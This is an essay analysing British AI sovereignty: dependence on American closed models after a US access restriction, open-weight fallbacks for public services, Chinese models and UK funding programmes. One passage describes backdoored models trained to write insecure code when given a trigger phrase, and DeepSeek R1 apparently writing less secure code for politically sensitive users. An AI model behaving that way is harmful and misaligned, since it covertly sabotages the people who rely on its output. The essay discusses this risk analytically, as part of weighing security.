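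The committee began its inquiry in April 2025 and focused on health and life sciences, quantum technology and space; AI was not its main subject. The American order came less than four weeks before the committee published its report. The report's warning about AI is a sensible reading of a striking event, but it isn't based on a study of how much Britain depends on American models or how much harm losing them would do.

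The MPs mainly criticised the idea of sovereignty as leverage, in which Britain can count a capability as sovereign without owning all the technology behind it. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that they used the Anthropic order to show its shortcomings. The MPs asked ministers to say how far Britain should rely on its own capability, on deals with trusted partners and on wider networks of allies, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*.

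Starmer had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment because it would reveal the country's weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that China and Russia probably knew these weaknesses already, while British companies were left "in the dark". It suggested that ministers could share any sensitive details privately with Parliament's intelligence committee, as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports.

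When Onwurah summarised the recommendations for the Commons, she covered strategy, investment, procurement and research security, but not open models. People who quote her warning in support of open weights are adding their own inference. A British closed model, or a contract with a French supplier, would also reduce the risk she described.

### What open weights would have changed in June

Anthropic has never published the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so other open models would not have given anyone access to them. A British firm running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines could have kept working, but with a less capable model. Firms could also have switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were still available, and for most customers this was easier than setting up servers.

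The cheapest fallback under an order as narrow as June's is therefore the supplier's previous model. Open weights would be much more valuable if an order covered everything a supplier sells, or everything American companies sell. The June order covered neither, and nobody can calculate the odds of a wider order from one narrow one. But a wider order would do far more damage, because it would also cut off the older models that firms have had years to build on. If it covered all American companies, a second American supplier would be no help.

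AISI would have gained little from open weights, because the strongest models are closed. It can test these models before release only if the developer agrees and the US government does not object.

### A hospital trust loses its supplier

Suppose an NHS hospital trust uses an American closed model to summarise referral letters, so that consultants see urgent patients first, and to check the trust's own software for security flaws. Late one Friday, the US government orders the supplier to stop serving foreigners, and this time the order covers every model.

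If the trust has no fallback, new letters arrive over the weekend without summaries. Staff can go back to reading every letter themselves, but only once they notice that the summaries are missing. If the software fails silently, an urgent referral may sit in a queue that nobody is checking. The first protection is therefore an alarm that sounds when summaries stop, which the trust can have without owning a model.

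If the trust had already copied an open model onto its own servers, and had tested it every few months on old letters for which consultants had agreed the right answers, the software would switch to that model and the summaries would continue. Summarising letters is repetitive work, so a model some months behind the frontier would probably do it about as well. The security checks would suffer more, because newer models find flaws that older ones miss.

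Preparing to use a replacement model matters more than downloading it. A trust that had only downloaded the model would still need to find suitable machines, rewrite its instructions for that model and check the results before using them in patient care. eWeek advises organisations to work out in advance which tasks depend on a few suppliers and how long each task would take to move.

Even a well-prepared trust would still depend on foreign companies:

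| What the trust needs | What a foreign government could do | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already on its servers | Nothing directly | Not until the model is out of date |
| Chips it already owns | Stop sales of replacements and spare parts | After some years, as chips fail |
| Machines rented from an American cloud company | Order the company to stop serving the trust | At once |
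| Software that runs the model | Stop updates and technical support | Within months, as security flaws appear |
| Better models in future | Stop developers publishing them | Gradually, as closed models improve |

Cloud hosting is the most urgent of these. If the trust runs its open model on machines in London rented from an American company, the fallback could fail at the same time as the main service. The Digital Sovereignty Brief cites an analysis by Maria Savona, of the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, which found 348 working data centres in Britain at the end of 2025. Ten groups held about three-fifths of their capacity, and a small number of global companies owned or controlled nearly all of it, so a data centre's location is a poor guide to who can switch it off.

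The government seems to understand this. On 7 July the Government Digital Service asked the cloud industry for at least two full-service regions under British jurisdiction, so that public services could move their work between them without leaving that jurisdiction. It also asked for systems that keep running when international connections are limited. These requests would be hard for existing American-owned sites to meet.

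A standby model also costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. One large server and half an engineer's time cost £225,200 a year at the prices used earlier for an insurance company. Suppose losing the summaries costs the trust £50,000 a day in overtime and delayed clinics. A 19-day cut-off, as long as Fable's, would cost £950,000. The standby would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above 24%.

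Ten trusts could share the server, because summaries for all of them would use only a small part of its capacity. Sharing would lower the break-even chance to 2.4%. A smaller model on a machine that the trust already owns might need only £12,000 a year of an engineer's time, which would lower the break-even chance to 1.3%. But the trusts would have to reserve their machines in advance, because a cut-off would affect every British customer at once and all of them would be looking for spare chips.

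On these calculations, small fallbacks for essential services make more sense than a spare copy of everything. The calculations also suggest a modest role for ministers, who could pay for shared servers and the regular tests that a single trust is likely to neglect.

### The best open weights are Chinese

An organisation that wants the strongest fallback would currently choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot in Beijing. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that had chosen Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. Companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

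The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Such a ban could also apply to British firms that supply the US government, even if British law let them use any model.

The security risk depends on how people use the model. A hospital that runs Kimi on its own servers sends nothing to China, so the usual worry about Chinese companies collecting data applies to Moonshot's online service, not the downloaded file. Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. A developer could train a model to work normally until it receives a particular phrase, and then write insecure code. Testers would have to guess the phrase, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out such a trigger. CrowdStrike found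 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code for politically sensitive customers. This looks a little like a hidden trigger, although CrowdStrike suspected it was an accident of training.

Hidden behaviour could do far more harm in code that controls the electricity grid than in a summary that a doctor checks against the letter. A ban limited to sensitive infrastructure is therefore easier to justify than a general one, and Britain could adopt something similar without giving up open models. The chairmen's warning about slow removal applies equally to American models, including Fable, which some software relied on.

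A British department that distrusts Chinese models can also use an American open model as its fallback. Washington can't switch off weights that the department already holds, so the fallback would still work under restrictions like those of June. Amazon's Ergo is weaker than Kimi, but few people would notice the difference in summaries of letters.

China may also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said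 that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Until a final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not stopped major releases. But officials can refuse even a simplified licence. If the rules take effect in this form, Beijing will have a legal means to block the release of a future model it considers too valuable or too dangerous to share.

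People could keep using weights they had already downloaded under any such rule, because the model runs without a connection to Moonshot's computers and thousands of identical copies exist in countries where Chinese law doesn't apply. Only British law could require the hospital to stop using its copy.

The file does become outdated, though. It contains no information from after its training, and nobody is obliged to correct its faults. After a year without new open releases, even the best open model would be well over a year behind the best closed models.

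A ban by China alone would do less damage, because British users could switch to American or French open models as those overtook Kimi, probably losing months rather than years. The serious danger is that the US and China both restrict new releases, or that companies in both countries decide publishing no longer pays. Britain can prepare by storing today's models, but that would not give it access to later ones.

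### Fallbacks or alliances

IPPR asks how Britain can make a cut-off less likely. It describes two camps. One thinks Britain cannot compete and should negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely less on the United States by working with more countries, and to build technology that others need. In November 2026, IPPR itself advised Britain to pool capabilities with other middle powers to make the group "indispensable", while continuing to use American frontier models. A government is less likely to cut off countries that could withhold something important in return.

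This is a larger-scale version of the leverage that the Commons committee had criticised in July. Britain had some leverage of its own in June, because it shares intelligence with the United States and AISI had just tested Fable for Anthropic, but this did not get it an exemption.

The European Union did no better. It negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yet the EU includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. IPPR could fairly answer that nobody threatened to withhold those machines over a three-week dispute, so the dispute did not test what an organised group could do. Still, a valuable asset gives a group leverage only if the group is willing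 to withhold it, and members would disagree about when to take that risk.

In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on certain models and said countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Open weights are one way to diversify, and Britain can start using them without waiting for an agreement.

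Open models cannot achieve what IPPR hopes for, however. A stock of them would not have given British banks access to Mythos 5 in July. If the most valuable work increasingly needs the newest closed models, a country with excellent open fallbacks would keep its hospitals running but still fall behind. Pooling might secure access to frontier models, but it would take years and depend on other governments.

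The two policies also reinforce each other. A government has time to negotiate restored access if its public services can run for a year on older models, but has to accept almost any terms if they would collapse within a week. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, made a similarly limited case in October, telling the Guardian that Britain should not depend "solely" on systems that others could restrict (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He wanted Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and suggested smaller, nationally owned models as a realistic way to get it.

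## What British programmes and proposals have delivered or promise

The government has for some time pursued, on a small scale, George Williamson's goal of AI that Britain can use without anyone's permission. Public bodies have published software for testing and using models, and ministers have offered computing time to people who write more such software. These programmes are tiny compared with the government's spending on chips, supercomputers and private AI companies, little of which has a clear link to open release.

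### What government teams have published

AISI's testing software, Inspect, is the most successful example. AISI released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect then runs the test on any model, open or closed, and keeps a log that others can check. Its users have included Apollo Research, Epoch AI and METR, an American group that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by themselves.

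These groups employ good programmers and could have written their own software, so their choice of Inspect is better evidence of its quality than a count of downloads. AISI pays for Inspect from its general budget and has not published an estimate of what it saves other testers. Funding for its maintenance looks fairly safe because the chancellor gave AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Inspect's success is a good reason for the government to publish its own tools, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone should publish model weights, because Inspect is ordinary open-source software.

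The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government's in-house AI team, also builds open-source tools. One of them, Caddy, helps advice-line staff answer callers' questions. Particle.news' *UK Launches Meta-Funded Open-Source AI Fellowship to Modernize Public Services* reports that Caddy halved call waiting times, but gives no details of the measurement. Even if the figure is right, a closed-source tool could have cut waiting times just as much. Openness helps when another organisation reuses the code instead of writing its own, so the government should also count how often that happens.

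Meta gave $1 million for a fellowship that brings outside experts into government for a year. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) suggested projects such as an assistant that handles sensitive documents entirely on government machines, and planning tools trained on British law. CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the plans included software that analyses pictures of roads to help councils decide which to repair first. Fellows would also build tools for defence staff who have no internet connection.

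The institute advertised ten places, so Meta's money comes to about £75,000 a fellow if shared equally. That is less than the £100,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer. It could cover most of the salaries but would leave little for computing.

The government will own everything the fellows make and says the systems will be open source. It can do both because an owner can license its work to everyone. For defence tools, though, "open source" may mean only that other departments can inspect and change them. The fellows were due to start in early 2026 and have not finished their year, so it is too early for a proper evaluation. The prime minister has abolished the technology department that was to host them.

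### A home for open-source talent

In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan declared that Britain would "now become the home of global open-source AI talent", a statement the Tony Blair Institute quoted with approval. This was an ambitious goal, since Public First had counted about six times as many contributors to open-source generative AI projects in the United States as in Britain.

Narayan announced practical help on 10 June, described in the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026). His department had just held a hackathon, a short programming competition, with Nvidia. The strongest projects would share 160,000 hours of AI chip time (GPU-hours) on public computers, worth just over £500,000, and get advice from i.AI. Ten developers under 30 would also join a board, chaired by Narayan, to advise on how government uses and develops AI.

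DeepSeek reported using roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, more than 17 times as many. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. The ratio is rough because some chips do more work in an hour than others, but the fund clearly could not pay for a new model like V3.

The fund would go much further on adapting existing models. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a small model the biology missing from its training data, they used two chips for 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours. The fund could cover more than 4,700 training runs of that size. Running a large model for the public takes more computing time, because a server with eight chips uses about 70,000 GPU-hours a year. The whole fund would run two such servers for about 14 months.

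Most of the winning projects probably need neither a new model nor a large one. Codeborough helps Londoners find the nearest library, toilet or polling station. Stella looks for grants that shops haven't claimed, and NeMo-Ray uses satellites to keep emergency calls working when phone masts fail. WaitWise finds NHS patients whose care has stalled and drafts letters to them. Before using WaitWise, a hospital would need to check its accuracy and its handling of patient records, and then somebody would have to maintain it for years. Free computing helps with the prototype but doesn't pay for the checks or the maintenance.

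### Where the larger sums go

In autumn 2026, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* described a new £1.1 billion plan that followed MPs' warnings about dependence on America. The figures match the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which the government published on 8 June, four days before the American restrictions. The restrictions therefore did not prompt the plan, though they may have changed how people described it.

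Most of the money is for computers and chips. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million will go to a national AI supercomputer. That includes £400 million for chips, of which the government promises to spend £150 million on new designs from start-ups and British firms. It will also put up to £150 million into an investment fund led by Playground Global of Silicon Valley.

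Public supercomputers can train open and closed models equally well, so their effect on openness depends on who gets to use them. The government has already given time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol to Cosine, whose model will probably be closed. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised over £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The University of Cambridge recommended tying this computing to open-source development. Ministers could do so by offering the cheapest time to developers who agree to publish their models' weights. This would need little new money, although some firms would refuse and other users would wait longer.

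The largest award that officials describe as open-source work went to universities. In June 2026 the government promised £60 million over six years to two laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London (UCL), according to Neowin's *UK funds £60M AI labs to challenge US tech dominance*. The UCL laboratory is meant to develop new open-source AI technology, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*.

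UKRI, the public body that funds research, initially promised each laboratory about £8 million and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. The original plan was to give one laboratory £40 million. The two laboratories will now get an average of about £30 million each if the remaining money is approved.

That first plan offered 3 million GPU-hours over 18 months, according to ResearchConnect's *Opportunity to Lead a Fundamental AI Research Lab*. This is nearly 19 times what the hackathon winners share and slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A British university team could train a large model with that allowance, but the laboratories exist to find new and cheaper methods. They may produce papers and code that help everyone, including closed developers, without ever releasing a model that a hospital could use.

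On 2 December 2026 the government awarded the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme that makes it an early customer of British AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) gives the details:

- Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.
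- Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the Ministry of Defence swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems underneath.

Both companies keep the intellectual property they create, so the contracts pay for using open models more than for publishing anything. The contracts still help departments prepare for a cut-off like June's. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that although a business can gain a good deal of control from open-weight models and domestic hosting, it still depends on foreign companies for the most capable models.

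Meeting Doubleword's target would save the most money if departments shared servers. If a department rents a server that is busy for only a tenth of the day, doubling the number of documents it can process saves nothing, because the department still has to rent it. If ten departments share that server and keep it fully busy, doubling its output lets them avoid renting a second one as demand grows.

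The October Budget package instead supports the use of proprietary models. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At face value, the credits are worth 400 times as much as the computing time for open-source builders. They cost the taxpayer nothing, and the laboratory may well need the best models available. But it could lose access to those models overnight if the US government repeated its June order.

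| Programme | Money | Link to open release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion | Computers and chips that open and closed developers can use |
| Scheme to buy from British AI firms | £180 million, with £5.1 million awarded so far | £2 million is for running open-weight models |
| Sovereign AI Fund, October increase | £60 million | Invests in British companies |
| University laboratories | £60 million over six years | UCL's is to develop open-source technology |
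| Fellowship | $1 million, from Meta | Tools are to be open source |
| Hackathon winners' fund | Just over £500,000 of computing | For open-source projects |

The chancellor also promised £60 million in the Budget for AI cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important British systems. These two items would do more about misuse than anything in the table. The slow repair of PHP is a reason to spend some of this money on fixing flaws as well as finding them.

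### Paying for tools and maintenance

In its 2024 *Post-election briefing*, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) asked the new government to invest £250 million in open-source AI over a parliament. A government unit of developers would work on software that matters to Britain, train interns and collaborate with projects such as the Allen Institute's OLMo. A separate fund, modelled on two German ones, would support projects outside government. The RSS did not say how to divide the money between the unit and the fund. Over five years, the total comes to £50 million a year, enough for 500 engineers if it paid for nothing else.

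The RSS wanted this money to build public trust and to help British firms compete with large technology companies and China. Building trust requires more than open weights, because the society complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data ChatGPT had learned from. Helping British firms compete on that scale is too ambitious for £50 million a year. The RSS also said that Britain should not pay for things that already exist or that companies could easily build themselves. By that test, a general-purpose open model was easier to justify in 2024 than now, when Moonshot and Alibaba give away strong ones. Maintaining free software still passes the test, because companies depend on it but few of them pay to repair it.

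The RSS replied that the risk of misuse warrants caution and suitable regulation but does not justify refusing to fund open models. This is reasonable for the testing tools and software libraries that make up much of its plan. Its claim that abuse of closed models is harder to see is less convincing. That may be true for the public, but OpenAI uncovered the Russian propaganda campaign because it could see what the operatives had asked ChatGPT.

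The Tony Blair Institute proposes a national open-source laboratory with a narrower aim. The plan would expand i.AI into a small permanent team with visiting fellows, reporting to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street. The laboratory would adapt foreign open-weight models for health and science, partly by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). It would also write tools for departments to share, prepare British data, maintain important open software and work with similar bodies abroad.

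The institute gives no cost. At the salary assumed earlier, a core of 50 engineers would cost about £5 million a year, excluding computing. Because i.AI's tools have had little public evaluation, ministers would do well to start with a team of about that size and expand it only if other departments reuse what it makes.

The best objection is that the laboratory would depend on American and Chinese companies continuing to publish new models. The institute answers that Britain cannot afford to compete at the frontier and would gain more from improving the software and data around other people's models. This is right as long as companies keep releasing new weights. If they stopped, the data and testing tools would still be useful with closed models. The plan is also a lot to ask of a small team, which would have to choose between maintaining old software and building new tools that ministers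 could announce.

OpenUK's *Making the UK the Home of Open Source* (2026) proposes a national foundation to hold open-source projects and their intellectual property in Britain. In July, OpenUK described this as a British version of the Linux Foundation, the American body that looks after many of the world's most important open-source programs (Saran, 2026, *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*).

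A foundation can stop one company from taking over a project that many others depend on. But anyone can copy open-source code, so the country where its legal owner is based usually matters less than whether somebody maintains it. A British foundation with no steady income would do little to keep code maintained. OpenUK also represents the developers who would benefit from a foundation. Public First's sponsor, Meta, would likewise benefit from the £100 million fund that Public First proposes to help small firms adopt open-source AI.

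### Building a British model

Cosine is building the most ambitious British model, Lumen Sovereign, but its plans do not include an open release. In *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, Cosine describes a model with about a trillion weights, divided into groups called experts. Only a few experts process each token, so the model uses 49.2 billion weights at a time. Partners should get early access in the last quarter of 2026, and the commercial launch is due in the first quarter of 2027.

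OpenUK has reported that the model will not be open source, and Cosine has not promised to publish the weights. Customers will be able to run it on their own machines, even without a connection to outside networks, so a bank that bought it could keep using it if outside access were cut off.

Taxpayers may be contributing more to Cosine's work than private investors. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so training Lumen on as much text would take about a third more computing than DeepSeek-V3 did, or roughly 3.7 million GPU-hours. That would be worth nearly £12 million at the price the government put on the hackathon winners' time. Cosine had raised only $8 million, or about £6 million, by June, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. If so, the size of the public contribution is the best objection to letting Cosine keep the results to itself.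 Its defenders could answer that the company needs to sell the model to pay for the next one.

Buyers should also ask which model, if any, Lumen's training started from. The Next Web reported that Cosine would build Lumen from scratch instead of fine-tuning an open-source model. Yet Cosine's timetable includes a phase that adds experts and continues training, which normally means enlarging an existing model. If Cosine trained that smaller model itself, "from scratch" is a fair description. If it started from a foreign open-weight model, Lumen could inherit any hidden behaviour in that model, and the claim of independence would be much weaker. The partners have so far signed memoranda, not contracts, so they can still insist that Cosine answer before they commit.

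The Alan Turing Institute's security centre has proposed a medium-sized open-weight model by late 2027. This is the only one of the main proposals that clearly means building a British open model. Its likely cost is easier to estimate than Lumen's, because training usually takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. For a model with 30 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text:

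6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 1.25 million hours, which would cost about £4 million at just over £3 an hour. Experiments and failed runs might triple that cost, and 50 staff for 18 months would add £7.5 million, for a total of about £20 million. The real figure could easily be twice that, particularly if the developers had to license their training data, but it would still be well within the government's means.

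A bigger problem is that few people might use the model. By late 2027, better models of the same size will probably be available for free, unless foreign developers have stopped publishing theirs. A British model would need to offer something those models lack. Its developers could publish the training data and filter out hazardous biology from the start. They could also give operators of power stations and hospitals a model of known origin. If they published only the weights, most of this advantage would disappear. Ministers would also have to pay for regular replacements.

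Adapting existing models is cheaper where Britain has a particular need. UCL, Bangor University and Nvidia are building a model that reasons in both English and Welsh, according to *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services*. Too little written Welsh exists to train one easily, so the team used OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1 to translate more than 30 million entries from Nvidia's open datasets. Free foreign models are thus helping to produce a model that foreign companies had little reason to make for about 850,000 speakers. Translated text can sound unnatural, so Welsh speakers should judge the result before public bodies rely on it.

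### Who should decide

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, warned ministers in a July 2026 letter that Britain could become "a high-value AI customer". The government published the letter in October. The council recommended mapping the country's AI infrastructure, appointing one official to coordinate investment, strengthening skills and data, and testing British models in public services, with time on national supercomputers. It also suggested considering the Turing Institute's model (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

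The Council for Science and Technology treats openness as only one option in this advice. It wants Britain to have enough influence over AI to meet its own goals and cope under pressure, while keeping trusted access to leading foreign models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). News reports of the letter give no cost. The proposal is weakened by the shortage of British models to test, and a trial that accepted only British ones could leave patients with a worse tool. Hospitals should compare British models with the best open and closed alternatives.

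| Proposal | Cost | What it would make central |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | £250 million over a parliament | Public funding for open tools and developers |
| Tony Blair Institute | Not stated | Open tools in public services, and adapted foreign models |
| OpenUK's foundation | Not stated | British ownership of open-source projects |
| Cosine | Public computing plus private money | A British model, probably closed |
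| Turing Institute's security centre | Perhaps £20 million, on the rough estimate above | A British open-weight model |
| Council for Science and Technology | Not stated | National capability, open or closed |

The proposals from the RSS and the Tony Blair Institute mostly concern software, staff and adapted models, which carry far less risk than a new frontier release. Neither organisation asks ministers to exempt open models from regulation or to make companies publish frontier weights, so someone could support either set of proposals while wanting strict limits on the most dangerous models.

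The council's request for one coordinator is understandable, because several bodies share responsibility for AI programmes. Narayan now works jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Computer Weekly, *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*, 2026). The Cabinet Office announced the December contracts, and UKRI funds the university laboratories. The Treasury and Cabinet Office launched another scheme for start-ups in August (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The trade body UKAI called the whole approach too fragmented (Woollacott, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, 2026).

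UKAI's members could gain from a larger national plan, but the group's complaint is fair. IPPR similarly found that governments are investing billions in sovereignty with little clarity about how much control they can achieve. More money would not provide that clarity. In September, technology executives asked for £20 billion for sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is 80 times the RSS's request, and without rules on publication it could all go to closed models.

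A coordinator's most useful first job would be to decide what the public gets in return for its money. Doubleword and Arondite keep what they invent, while UCL's laboratory is supposed to develop open-source technology. Both arrangements can make sense, because a company needs something to sell and a university usually doesn't. Cosine is harder to judge because it is a private company that may have built much of its model using a public computer. The government could ask it to publish an older version of Lumen each time it releases a new one. Researchers and small firms would then benefit somewhat from the public computing, and Cosine could still sell its best model.

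## What other countries' laws and funding for open models show

France, Switzerland and India have all spent public money on open models, and Public First cites France and India as evidence that Britain is falling behind. Such comparisons are weak evidence because the three countries differ from Britain in wealth, languages, electricity prices and the companies that already had laboratories there, and nobody knows what would have happened without the public money. But each case gives some idea of what a government can buy that foreign companies aren't already giving away.

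### France and Mistral

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, joined the company's first funding round two months later, but the American firm Lightspeed led the €105 million round. That September Mistral published a model with 7 billion weights under a licence that let anyone use it for any purpose.

French backing evidently did not commit Mistral to openness, and the company soon began to keep some of its best models closed. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. A few months earlier, France, Germany and Italy had pressed the EU to let developers of such models regulate themselves, partly to protect European companies like Mistral. In 2025 Mistral published the weights of its Small models but kept Medium 3 closed, and in December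 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3.

Mistral's investors gained a great deal. They valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when the Dutch company ASML bought about 11% of it. Public First says state backing was meant to draw in private money. It may have helped, but Americans invested from the start, and founders with their record would probably have raised money anyway.

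Mistral gave France a supplier under French law that will install and maintain a model. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Downloading a model from Alibaba does not include this service, but a French company selling closed models could also have provided it. France did not need to pay for free weights, because Meta was already giving away Llama 2 when Mistral published its first model. British firms got Mistral's open models without Britain paying anything.

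### Switzerland and Apertus

Switzerland paid for a fully open model, Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list a core team of about twenty people and two advisers from the law firm Vischer. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* describes a model built to meet the EU's AI rules, with personal information removed.

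The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule used for the Turing Institute's proposed model. The computing would cost about £14 million at the same chip speed and price, before salaries and failed runs. The Swiss already had a large public supercomputer, so their extra spending on computing was probably lower.

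Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and some real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. In the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, the developers call it competitive with the top open models of the same size. Both assessments could be right, since even the best models of that size are far weaker than Kimi.

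Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, uses a fine-tuned Apertus for in-house translation. A fine-tuned Qwen or Mistral model could probably have done that job, because Italian is well represented in most training data. Romansh, with about 60,000 speakers, is a better case for public money. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Persönlich, reports that Apertus has become much better at Romansh, and that the organisation representing Romansh speakers says its own translation system contributed. Still, the Welsh project at UCL and Bangor is pursuing a similar goal more cheaply with the help of foreign models.

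Swiss funding for Apertus gave researchers a model whose learning they can trace back to its data, and it left a public institution with people who know how to train a large model. Free foreign weights could not supply either benefit, but neither guarantees that anyone will use Apertus. The team also lacks the steady user feedback that a company running a popular chatbot collects. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, the AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. A British public model would need a similar arrangement from the start.

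### India's public computers

India mainly pays for computing. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly £1 billion) over five years. The mission lets start-ups and universities rent AI chips for about ₹65 an hour, well under £1. By comparison, the chip time given to British hackathon winners was valued at just over £3 an hour.

In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and offered it 4,096 chips for six months. Running them day and night would give about 18 million GPU-hours, more than 110 times what the hackathon winners will share. Sarvam's first release to come under public scrutiny, Sarvam-M, was a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and critics mocked it for having few downloads. In February 2026 the company presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion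 weights, and later published both.

India has 22 officially recognised languages, many with tens of millions of speakers and little good text online. Foreign developers serve these speakers poorly, so India has a stronger reason than Britain to train its own models. But Sarvam made considerable progress by adapting French weights to build Sarvam-M. The public funding should be judged by whether the new models outperform a well-adapted foreign one in Tamil or Marathi by enough to justify the cost. Sarvam's own benchmark scores are not enough to establish that, and Indian public services have not used the models for long.

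### Whether Britain is falling behind

Public First compares Britain with France, India and the United States on public funding, national champions, computing and strategy. These measures mostly cover what governments spend or announce, so a country that spent £1 billion on open models would look better than one that got the same models for free.

Public First also lists outcomes, but they match the claim poorly. The $3.4 billion it cites as raised by Indian AI start-ups in 2024 covers AI companies of every kind. The same study ranks Britain third in the world for private AI investment. It praises the 32% yearly growth in India's open-source contributors, although Britain has more than nine times as many per million people. It counts Mistral's valuation as a success for open source, though Mistral also sells closed models.

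The American example undermines the argument for a national strategy. By Public First's account, the United States leads the world in open-source AI without a formal "open-source-first" mandate, so its lead did not come from the kind of strategy that Britain lacks. The comparison also leaves out Switzerland, as well as Germany and Japan, which both ranked ahead of Britain in Public First's own count of contributors. With only four countries compared, Britain would have a one-in-four chance of coming last if the order were random.

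Public First is right that Britain has spent less on open models than France or India. Its statement that Britain had no dedicated funding is now slightly out of date, because ministers have since offered the hackathon winners £500,000 of computing and backed UCL's laboratory. But Public First has not shown that spending less has left Britain worse off. Meta paid for the study and would benefit from the spending it recommends.

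### When companies stop publishing

Meta's behaviour is the best reason not to base a policy on the company continuing to release its models openly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. Public First's report, which has a foreword praising Meta's Llama models, came out the same year.

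Other companies have done much the same. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 but kept GPT-3 closed the next year, and Alibaba withheld its Qwen 3.7 generation. A company that is behind gains attention and users by publishing its model, but one with a model people will pay for has more to lose by doing so. Hogarth told the Lords that such releases are "not altruistic", and what companies have done since supports that view.

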